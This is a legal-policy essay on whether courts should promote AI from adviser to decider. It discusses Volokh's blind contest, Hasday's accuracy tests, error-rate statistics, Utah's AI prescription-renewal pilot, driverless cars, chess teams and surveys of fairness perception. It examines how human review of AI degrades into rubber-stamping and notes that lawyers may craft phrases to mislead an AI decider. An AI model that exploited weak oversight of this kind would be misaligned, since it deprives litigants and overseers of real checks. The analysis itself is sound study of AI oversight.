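The researcher Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies require. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

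Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using a tool, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. None of the courts piloting AI drafts has published evidence that its judges catch the software's mistakes, so by this standard they have a lot left to do.

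Green's claim about human ability is too broad for some tools, such as the risk scores that judges often override and the assistant that helped law students check default judgments. But he could reply that he would allow the default-judgment tool because its designers tested people using it. The evidence on people signing finished drafts under time pressure fits his claim much better.

By contrast, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating the parties with dignity or taking responsibility, and that lawmakers should specify which they want. A supplier who loses may well care that a person heard her. But serving these purposes doesn't make rulings more accurate, and a judge who takes responsibility for rulings she had no time to read is in the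 position Green warns about.

The Quebec case is a better reply. Osman couldn't challenge the arbitrator's legal reasoning, however bad, because courts there don't correct an arbitrator's errors of law. It won only because the law required a human to decide. Weak oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable, but without any such rule Osman would have had no remedy.

### What full automation would require

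Full automation would remove the human signature, and this would be easiest in American arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require arbitrators to be human. The American Arbitration Association could drop its signature step by rewriting its rules and asking parties to agree, although the first losing party would probably argue in court that a machine's output isn't an award. France's ban on machine arbitrators is in a code that the government can amend by decree, without a vote in parliament. Courts in other countries might still refuse to enforce the resulting awards.

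In England, senior judges can rewrite their position statement whenever they like, but binding AI judgments in the courts would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. In August 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that machines shouldn't make autonomous judicial decisions without the parties' fully informed consent (Sinha, 2026, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*).

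EU lawmakers could amend the AI Act fairly quickly, since the postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. A member state can already authorise some automated decisions by statute under the GDPR's exception. The harder obstacle is the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantee. Neither of Europe's top courts appears to have decided whether software can be such a tribunal. If they held that it can't, amending the Charter or the Convention would need the agreement of every country bound by it.

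California would have to amend its constitution, which usually takes two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 states. Congress might try a smaller step for the federal courts. It already lets magistrate judges issue final judgments when both sides consent, and the Supreme Court has accepted this partly because life-tenured judges appoint and supervise the magistrate judges. A similar law for AI would face the objection that magistrate judges, unlike AI, are people.

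The duty to examine has no such protection. Judges could stop reading files without anyone repealing a rule. A court with 10,000 cases per judge could keep every signature the law requires while software decided nearly all the cases.

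## When should an AI move from adviser to decider?

A court in that position has made its AI the decider without choosing to. It could instead make the change openly, for one kind of case at a time, after the software has passed a test. Volokh, whose 2019 essay imagined the AI staff attorneys, calls this step the "AI Promotion" and probably still offers the fullest argument for it.

### From interpreter to judge

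Volokh begins with courtroom interpreters, who are expensive, often hard to find and sometimes wrong. He sees no good reason to refuse software that translates as well as the interpreters a court actually hires. He turns next to software that writes briefs, since a client only wants a brief that persuades. He then considers AI staff attorneys and AI magistrate judges, which draft and recommend while a human judge decides, and AI assistants that help the judge assess the evidence. He has AI replace the judge only after these steps, at first in cases that apply existing law. AI then replaces the jury, and finally the judges who develop the law.

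Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from its order. He thinks anyone who accepts the AI brief-writer has accepted nearly everything an AI judge needs, except the component that scores the rival opinions and picks a winner. He thinks the serious obstacles are practical, above all hackers and people who exploit glitches in the program. He expects that AI judges would eventually require constitutional changes.

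He proposes a blind test to decide when the software is good enough. He names it after John Henry, the railway worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. The program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of perhaps ten experts grades all the work without knowing which came from a machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. A cautious court could insist that most or nearly all of the panel agree.

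Volokh deliberately compares AI with average people, a test he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". A railway deciding whether to buy a drill should compare it with ordinary workers, because it can't hire a team of John Henrys. The relevant average depends on the job. Software that would rule on unpaid invoices should be compared with ordinary trial judges, and an AI candidate for the Supreme Court with respected appeal judges.

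While the AI is an adviser, the judge checks whether each draft persuades her. Once the AI passes the test and becomes the decider, the court has already judged it reliable and stops checking each draft. Law firms do the same when they make an associate a partner. Volokh thinks this would save time and also keep judges from overriding the AI out of prejudice. The Virginia sentencing study's findings on the treatment of black defendants give his concern about prejudice some support.

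A court's software supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, which weakens the comparison with a new partner at a law firm. The Kleros researchers found that even a move to the next version of Claude could tilt results against customers. A promotion from adviser to decider would have to apply to one version of the software, and a new version would have to qualify again.

### Two courts with the same adoption rate

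Volokh would consider promoting AI staff attorneys to judges once judges regularly choose to adopt their drafts. But a high adoption rate, like a low rate of edits, may only mean that judges have stopped checking the drafts.

The rate at which judges adopt AI drafts doesn't distinguish an accurate AI from one whose errors the judges miss. For example, judges in two courts might each adopt 98% of drafts. In the first court, the AI is wrong in 2 of every 100 drafts, and the judges catch both errors. In the second, it is wrong in 10 of every 100, and the judges catch only two. If both courts then let the AI decide alone, the first will issue 2 wrong rulings per 100 and the second will issue 10. Setting a target adoption rate for this change would also reward carelessness, because a court whose judges never open the file will reach any target sooner than a court whose judges do.

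In both courts, letting the AI decide would add only two wrong rulings per 100, because the judges were correcting only that many. The adoption rate is therefore decent evidence that review has little effect, which the second court could take as a reason to improve its review instead of dropping it.

### What a blind contest would take

The contest avoids this problem because nobody on the panel has a draft to defer to, but it would be a lot of work. If ten trial judges and the AI each ruled on ten motions like the restaurant owner's, the panel would have to read 110 rulings of 15 pages each, or 1,650 pages, plus 2,000 pages in the ten files. At a minute a page, each member would need about 61 hours.

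The panel members should read each case file and write down their own result before they read the rulings. Otherwise, a ruling that leaves out an important email on page 170 could still seem clear, well organised and convincing to them. After grading, they could also guess which rulings came from the AI. If they guess much better than chance, the test wasn't really blind.

Ten motions are also too few, because an AI that makes a disastrous mistake in one motion in 20 has a 60% chance of making none in ten.

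Volokh would have the panel grade persuasiveness, because he argues that experts whom an argument has persuaded have concluded that its result is correct. This is reasonable for pure questions of law, where lawyers can't check an answer independently and informed agreement is about as close as they get. He accepts that findings of fact need a different test. But law and fact are hard to separate in a written ruling, and the simulation with AI advocates showed how often better advocacy can win a case. An AI that has learned to please expert readers could win the contest by writing better than the judges, without reading the files any more carefully than they do.

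### A correct answer without a legal reason

Some critics would reject an AI judge however well it performed. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants for the sake of argument that software could perfectly predict a good judge's decisions, but argues that it still shouldn't judge.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that has studied the patterns in all existing legal texts and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write in any case. The people of its world give it the judge's job. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and when Tom asks why, it can only answer that strings of characters like these tend to follow certain other strings. Tom wanted a justification for the order, and this answer isn't even an attempt at one. In Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view, a decent legal system owes people both the right outcome and a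 reason of the right kind. He thinks any AI that works from statistical correlations has the monster's problem, however accurate it becomes.

He accepts the monster in some jobs. It could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist's own forecast also rests on correlations. A newspaper could print the monster's prediction of what a critic will write about a novel, because nobody needs the review to actually come from the critic's reasons.

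Volokh had taken the opposite position five years earlier, arguing that we should consider the output and not the method. If a program diagnoses illness reliably, we should use it, however it works. He does require an AI judge to publish a reasoned opinion with each result. So if the AI rules against the supplier, she gets a legal answer, for instance that "sort out what we owe" never admits that any particular sum is due. She can challenge that answer on appeal as she could a human judge's.

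Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that this opinion is just more predicted text, and that its reasons played no part in producing the result. The disagreement is about whether a legal reason must have led to the decision or only has to support it. Appeal courts mostly ask only whether the reasons support the decision. They examine the written reasons, and the US Supreme Court has refused to let parties question a decision-maker about how he reached his view. The Quebec judge who annulled the arbitration award leaned towards the view that reasons must lead to the decision, since he treated writing them as part of deciding.

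If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, his objection also applies when the AI is only an adviser. A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it gives the supplier the same correlations under a human name. Her signature helps only if she works through the reasons and accepts them as her own, so his argument supports a duty to examine the case as much as it supports a ban on AI judges.

### Showing that the AI is more accurate

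Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, thinks most writers on AI judges have wrongly settled for asking whether such judges are accurate enough to justify the savings. In his view, people would much more easily accept an AI judge that was more accurate than the human one. He points out that Volokh's contest measures expert opinion about persuasiveness, not accuracy, and describes three ways to show that an AI judge is accurate.

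One sign that an AI is ready to decide is that everyone agrees it is more accurate than people. This has happened in professional baseball, where a tracking system can judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area in which the batter is expected to hit the ball. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even people who want to keep them concede that the machine is better. But agreement about accuracy didn't settle what the rule should be. The official zone is three-dimensional, and umpires usually don't call a strike when a pitch only clips the zone's lower front or upper back edge. Players and fans expect this, so a machine that applied the rule book exactly would surprise them, even though its calls would be accurate.

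Baseball's minor leagues tested two versions of automated umpiring. In one, the machine called every pitch. In the other, a human umpire made the calls and each team could appeal a limited number of them to the machine. Major League Baseball chose the appeals version for its 2026 season. This reverses Judge Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes, because the human decides first and the machine reviews the appeals. A court could use the appeals version where the answer is easy to verify, such as whether a creditor's sworn declaration is in the file.

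Few legal questions are like that, so Hasday proposes measuring the AI and trial judges against appeal courts. A court would collect rulings that were appealed, have the AI decide the same cases from the original papers, and count how often the AI and the trial judge each reached the appeal court's result. This takes little extra work because the files already exist. One weakness is that losing parties appeal only a small and unusual share of cases. Another is that appeal judges see the trial ruling and defer to its findings of fact, which favors the trial judge over the AI. If the AI still matched the appeal courts more often, that would be impressive, as long as the appeal decisions weren't in its training data.

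The last route is to look at how the AI decides. Hasday relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy rises as the group grows. Under these conditions, if 11 judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right nearly 99% of the time. So software that reliably predicted what most qualified judges would decide should be more accurate than one judge picked from among them. This is the best defence of the claim that models staying close to judges' average sentence may sentence more accurately than judges do.

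Shared errors are the weak point, as with the confirmation tree. If most judges would skim past the email, the predicted majority will too. This route also requires the AI to do exactly what the syntax monster does.

### How many clean cases are enough?

However the court defines an error, it has to decide how many checked cases to require. If the checkers find no errors in *n* cases, the court can say with 95% confidence that the AI's true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because an AI with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* cases in a row right, and that chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*.

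If an AI makes no errors in 300 cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5% of the time. Each error the checkers find lengthens the trial period needed to reach the same confidence.

| Errors found | Cases needed to support "under 1%" | Cases needed to support "under 0.1%" |
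|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Properly checking 300 cases takes 1,000 hours at three hours and twenty minutes per 200-page file, or more than half a year of one judge's time. A court can reasonably spend that time on a type of motion it sees thousands of times a year. But the result means less than it appears to unless several conditions hold.

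The checkers have to notice the errors. If they catch only half of them, finding no errors in 300 cases supports an AI error rate of "under 2%". To catch them all, checkers probably have to decide each case before they see the AI's answer.

The court has to set the number of cases in advance. If it waits for a run of 300 clean cases and restarts the count after every error, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will reach that run after about 1,900 cases on average.

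The trial cases also have to resemble the later ones. If one late-invoice motion in 100 depends on a document like the supplier's email, a trial of 300 motions will include about three. Even if the AI gets all three right, its error rate on such motions could be as high as 63%. A court concerned about these motions would have to collect old examples and test the AI on them separately.

Moving an AI from adviser to decider can change the cases it receives. When a judge reads every draft, a lawyer gains little from finding a phrase that misleads the AI. Once the AI decides, the lawyer has good reason to look for one, and the AI's clean record as an adviser doesn't show how it handles people trying to fool it.

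Volokh suggests trying out AI judges in arbitration first. This is attractive because both sides have agreed to the process and nobody has to amend a constitution. Arbitration can show whether people will accept an AI's decisions, but it is a poor way to measure errors, because parties who volunteer are unusual and few mistakes in awards ever come to light. The American Arbitration Association's version, which keeps a human signature, has so far had too few cases to test acceptance or accuracy.

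### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any court in letting AI decide. Since January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions, under a state programme that suspends certain rules for companies testing AI. Under the plan, doctors check a first batch of its decisions before they take effect, and the system then acts alone. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection has little force here, because a patient who needs more blood pressure tablets wants them to be safe and doesn't need a justification in the legal sense.

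The patient proves her identity, photographs the label of her current prescription and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system also checks a national prescription network. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply to her pharmacy; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and the original list of about 190 drugs left out controlled substances. The service costs $4.

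The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives an AI more independence in steps. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each of the AI's decisions before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of prescription renewals each month.

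Other accounts give a larger first batch. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean at least 2,250 checked renewals across the nine or more classes on the agreement's drug list. This figure fits the pilot's pace better. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, found the whole pilot still in the first phase after seven months, and it would probably have moved on long before if 250 patients in total had been enough.

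The rule above would support an error rate under 1.2% for a class with 250 clean renewals, but the results weren't clean. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

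Doctronic has publicised the 97%, but its method of counting can only raise the figure, because the second doctor reviews only the renewals that the first one queried. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first doctor queries 90, the second clears about 60 of those, and 30 remain in doubt. If the second doctor also reviewed the 910 that the first had passed, and was as demanding as the first, she would query about 80 of them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic.

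*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports later figures that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Many of the others probably ended before the AI assessed them, for instance at the identity check, since it had recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed earlier. Doctors flagged 13 renewals over safety, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on these. The flagged share would be more than 2% if doctors reviewed the renewals the AI completed, and about 0.6% if they reviewed all the requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

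The AI's other mistakes mostly went in the safe direction. Doctors judged that 31% of the cases it passed to them hadn't needed a doctor. Fierce Healthcare quotes a company founder saying it can "tune the system" to approve more. That would be sensible, but it would change the system the doctors had been checking, so the count of clean cases should start again.

The pilot's baseline is the ordinary doctor, Volokh's ordinary schlub. The company noted in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' medical records, and compared the AI with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair if the question is whether patients will be worse off than now. Alan Smith, who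 chairs the state's medical licensing board, thinks the present standard should be higher. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed.

The missing medical records raise the same problem as page 170. The system asks patients about recent blood tests, but Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in a medical journal who found no public evidence that it can see the results. If it can't see them, it can't send a worrying result to a doctor.

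### How Utah could take the job back

A case returns to a doctor when it falls outside the guidelines, when the information conflicts, or when the patient or pharmacist asks. The agreement also lets the state end the whole pilot at any time and for any reason. News From The States reports that the state may change or cancel the pilot if the AI misses its safety benchmarks. But the agreement only lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. It sets no passing score for any of these measures, or for leaving the first phase.

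The medical board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, and its members complained that nobody had consulted them. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That was a good reason at the time, but it will no longer hold once the second phase begins. The state has since set up a working group with the board. It has also taken several drugs off the list after safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Removing drugs one at a time returns those refills to human control and is probably easier than cancelling the pilot.

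The later phases could include fewer reviews than the agreement says. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that applied to the 1,000 patients in the agreement, doctors would review only 100 of them, and finding no errors would support an error rate under 3%. Finding no errors in all 1,000 would support a rate under 0.3%.

The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. It allows one extension, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on November 19. There is no public report of the AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor checking them first.

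Utah's newer pilots fix some of these faults. In October the state approved three more, including one in which August AI will renew prescriptions. Renewals will be reviewed before they are issued at first, and only after they are issued in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside evaluators will assess the products independently. The companies also need regulators' written approval before each later phase, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, so a human will have to decide on each move to a later phase, which the original agreement doesn't clearly require.

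### Taking the driver out of the car

Volokh compares AI judges to self-driving cars, which in his view only have to match ordinary drivers. The companies that build these cars have already given the software more authority in stages. They first test each car with a safety driver, who takes over when the software goes wrong, and then remove the driver in one area after another. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to several other cities. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the service to the public.

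A safety driver may rarely take over because the car drives well or because the driver isn't watching, so counting takeovers has the same flaw as counting how often a judge changes a draft. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

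A company can also prove little about the worst accidents before it removes the driver. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Companies have had to rely on more common events, such as minor crashes, and assume that cars that avoid those will also avoid the rare fatal ones. A court would be making the same kind of assumption if it tested its AI on ordinary motions and then trusted it with unusual ones.

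California has moved an AI back from deciding alone to working under human supervision. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, as it had before it received those permits. The state acted because of a single crash and the company's lack of candour, without applying any numerical limit.

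A court can't rely on that kind of trigger. Bystanders can see a car dragging a pedestrian, but when an AI wrongly dismisses the supplier's suit, the result looks like any other dismissal. The court would have to look for errors and decide beforehand how many are too many. It could rehear 300 random cases a year and take the work back from the AI if it finds seven or more errors. An AI that is still wrong 1% of the time would reach that threshold in about 3% of years, while one whose error rate had risen to 3% would reach it in about 80% of years.

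Unlike road crashes, most court mistakes can be undone. When the alarm goes off, the court could reopen the year's rulings for any losing party who asks, so a supplier whose email the software missed would have her case reconsidered. But the court would also need judges to decide new cases. If the AI had been deciding 9,000 motions a year, even at 20 minutes each the court would need almost two full-time judges, whom it may no longer employ.

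## Can a hybrid last, or does it only delay full automation?

It matters whether courts that now combine judges and AI will keep doing so, because a court that no longer employs enough judges to take its cases back can't easily return to a hybrid arrangement. In this debate, some people want a person to take part in every case, while others would accept software deciding most cases if people heard appeals and settled new questions of law. Several of the best arguments for human judges support human appeals but not a human in every case.

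### The cost of checking

Demetrius Floudas, a lawyer and visiting scholar in AI governance at Cambridge, expects courts to start using AI in traffic disputes and debt claims. Once AI has proved faster and cheaper there, he argues, backlogs and tight budgets will push courts to give it more cases. He doesn't think using AI only as an adviser would relieve the pressure, because due process would require a person to certify everything the AI found, leaving the judge with as much work as before. He thinks nobody could properly audit thousands of rulings a day, and he expects judges to end up rubber-stamping them, much like social media moderators.

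He is right about omissions, which a judge can catch only by reading the whole file. But many other checks take much less time than the work being checked. Finding a precedent about vague emails might take an hour, while confirming that it exists takes a minute. Under Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes, the lawyers would do most of the checking and the judge would look only at what they contested.

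Cost is a harder problem. Software is getting cheaper faster than human labor, so human review will become nearly the whole cost of a decision. Utah's prescription service charges $4 per renewal. A doctor paid $120 an hour would use up that fee in two minutes, which may be one reason the state's agreement eventually cuts reviews to 5–10% of renewals. This pressure will probably reach private arbitration before the courts. A provider that dropped the human arbitrator could charge much less than $2,500, and its competitors would have to respond. Courts rarely face such competition, but they are under pressure from queues, which AI lengthens by making it easier to sue.

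So far this is a prediction. No court is known to have stopped requiring a judge's signature because of its backlog, even in Brazil, where most judges in the CNJ's survey use AI. But courts have had these tools for only a few years, and a judge can keep signing rulings long after she has stopped reading them. Floudas doesn't welcome the outcome he describes, and warns that treating machine judges as inevitable progress would mean giving up a choice people still have.

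### How accurate the AI would have to be

A court with enough judges might still take them off its cases if they made the rulings worse. We can work out when judges would do so using the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second judge decides whenever the first judge and the AI disagree. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both judges reject it. As before, *a* is the AI's chance of being right, *h* is a judge's, and their errors are independent.

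- The judges help when the AI is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *a*) × *h*².
- They do harm when the AI is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *a* × (1 − *h*)².

The AI alone does better once the harm exceeds the help, which happens when

*a* > *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

If judges are right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 94%. Such a judge is right four times for every error, and the AI has to be right 16 times, the square of four, for every error.

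| A judge is right | The AI alone wins above | Judge's errors per 1,000 cases | AI's errors per 1,000 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 300 | 155 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 200 | 59 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 100 | 12 |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50 | 3 |

When judges are good, the AI must be far more accurate to beat the tree. If they are right 95% of the time, the AI alone does better only if it makes fewer than about one mistake for every 18 of theirs.

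The AI alone overtakes other arrangements at a much lower accuracy. If a judge who is right 80% of the time responds to an AI adviser as people did in the ten datasets behind the tree, the AI alone does better than she does with its advice once it is right more than about 83% of the time. Shared errors also lower the accuracy at which the AI catches up. In the earlier example, when judges struggled with the same cases as the AI, an AI that was right 90% of the time was already as accurate as the tree.

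Volokh expects the software to keep improving while the average person improves slowly, if at all. If so, the AI will eventually pass any threshold short of perfection. But a court may not know when this has happened, because nobody has reliable values of *h* and *a* for motions like the restaurant owner's. The AI could pass the threshold years before the court notices, or the court could drop its judges, wrongly believing it had.

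### What happened to chess teams

Chess is easier to score because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Players have been testing human-computer teams since the 1990s. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

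A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any mix of people and machines. The entrants included Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, and grandmasters working with computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were unusually good at comparing the programs' suggestions and choosing which positions the programs should examine more deeply.

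In chess, teams of humans and programs seem to have kept an edge over programs alone for some years after a program beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. In a 2014 tournament, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, though that tally isn't adjusted for how many of each took part. Programs kept improving, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading program, and lost none. Human helpers now appear to add very little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult programs, almost every game is a draw.

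Human-computer chess teams remained useful for well over a decade after a machine first beat the champion, and then the human contribution nearly disappeared. This fits the accuracy argument, but it also suggests that the hybrid stage can be long and worth having. Courts may benefit less from it, because Cramton and Stephen could compare three programs and direct their analysis, while a judge with a queue of drafts mostly signs or rejects what one program wrote.

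People still follow human chess players, and ordinary tournaments ban them from consulting programs, because fans care who makes the moves. Human judges might also last if litigants care who makes the ruling.

### Would people accept a machine's ruling?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how fair Americans find a procedure when a person or an algorithm makes the decision. In September 2020, 1,710 participants each read one of three stories about a man named John Smith, who seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The stories varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could work out how each factor had affected the decision. Every story described the decider as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of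 the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was not clearly larger for the manslaughter sentence, with ten years of prison at stake, than for the camera. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30, with no clear difference in either increase between the human and the algorithm. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as highly as a judge who offered neither.

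That comparison favors AI only where human courts skip hearings or explanations. A judge who holds a hearing and explains her decision would still be ahead of an algorithm that does the same. But many people get neither from a human court, and software could probably give everyone a hearing at little extra cost. A debtor who now loses by default might find that an improvement.

Participants' beliefs about the decider's accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, and their beliefs about its thoroughness for another 27%. John's opportunity to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. These shares depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can verify. If the shares are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges comes from a belief that they do the job better, and published evidence of an AI's accuracy could change that belief.

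Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found a similar fairness gap between human and automated decisions among 4,250 people in Germany. They tested government decisions instead of court cases: a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Reasons that addressed the person's own situation improved the ratings more than a general statement of the rules did. They also raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, which narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. Language models can write individual reasons cheaply, so this advantage of human judges may not last.

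The experiments most relevant to hybrids appeared in July 2026 in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. The two experiments had 7,651 participants in all and included a human judge who considers an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This arrangement closed the fairness gap entirely among White and conservative participants, and partly among Black liberals. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, and even minimal review was enough to close the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token judge can make a flawed system look legitimate.

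This weakens the hope that public opinion will keep human review honest. People appear to want a judge present, but they don't give a court much credit for letting her read the file. A real supplier who lost $40,000 might be less forgiving than someone reading a short story about John Smith, but only if she learned that the judge had spent one minute on her case.

### Which reasons need a human in every case?

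Judges answer to the public because they are appointed or elected and can be disciplined or removed. If an AI wrongly dismisses the supplier's suit, no one person made that decision. But a named official could answer for the software as a whole and have the power to withdraw it, as Utah's regulators can with the prescription service. That requires a person in charge of the system and a way for the supplier to reach her, but not a person in each case.

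Mercy is harder to move to a higher level of decision-making. Ehrlich lists six things people want from a judge: accuracy, fidelity to the law, disinterest, emotional discipline, productivity and conscience. He rates AI as good as or better than people at the first five but thinks it entirely lacks conscience, which he defines as the ability to feel that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for another way. Judges usually do this quietly, by finding an ambiguity in a statute or a difference from an earlier case. When the California appeal justice Anthony Kline openly refused to follow a precedent in 1997, the state's judicial commission began disciplinary proceedings against him.

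Ehrlich acknowledges that some cases look routine until the result strikes the judge as wrong. A court that sends only unusual cases to people may miss these. The losing party will usually notice, though, so the court could let her ask for a human on the ground that the result is unjust, even if she can't point to a legal mistake. Software might also flag harsh results without feeling anything about them. Neither safeguard would protect someone who gives up when the first letter arrives.

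Judges also develop the law, mostly in appeal courts. Few trial rulings decide anything new, but new questions often arise in ordinary disputes. In 2023 a trial judge in Saskatchewan ruled that a farmer who answered a text message with a thumbs-up emoji had agreed to a contract to deliver flax, and ordered him to pay about C$82,000. A court that kept human judges only for novel questions would need some way to recognise that a case like this raised one.

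*“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (2019) raises the related worry that hybrids may make the law stagnate, because legal systems already favour precedent and a rule or procedure is harder to change once someone has turned it into an algorithm. This applies more to programs with fixed rules than to language models. A court can instruct a model to follow a new ruling in every case from the next morning, which is much faster than retraining a thousand judges. Getting the new ruling is harder. If the software decides every emoji case by analogy with old letters, and nobody appeals, no human judge will get the chance to reconsider the rule.

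Some people value the hearing itself. Chen and colleagues discuss the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought a court is distinctive because it lets the affected person present proofs and reasoned arguments. On his view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't judge. Language models do at least change their answers when the arguments change, sometimes too readily. A litigant may still want to speak to a person, and this is the one reason for keeping humans involved that could apply in every case. It would justify a right to a human hearing, which people could decline.

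Many people would probably decline a human judge for small matters. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, David Lat writes that he would have let a "judge-bot" decide his traffic ticket if it had ruled immediately. He suggests a pilot in which both sides agree to an AI judge and can appeal to a human one.

Constitutions and statutes often do require a human in every case, but mostly only to sign.

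### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Some legal scholars think people seek a lasting hybrid because they wrongly assume that AI which helps a judge must be safer than AI which replaces her, much as shoppers assume that the mid-priced of three products is the sensible buy. If the judge gradually comes to rely on the software, she has handed over the decision without anyone approving the change. This could be worse than open automation, because a court that expects a person to catch the errors will test an AI assistant less strictly than an AI judge. People are also poor at spotting mistakes in work they do badly themselves, and courts give that kind of work to AI first.

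These scholars would divide judging into smaller tasks and give each one entirely to a person or to software that has been shown to do it. Software could handle intake, transcripts and document formatting, and remove names from published rulings. The judge would still do the legal reasoning and assess the evidence. Where human and AI contributions can't be separated, as with a draft ruling, the court would have to decide openly who does the work, even if that meant banning AI from it.

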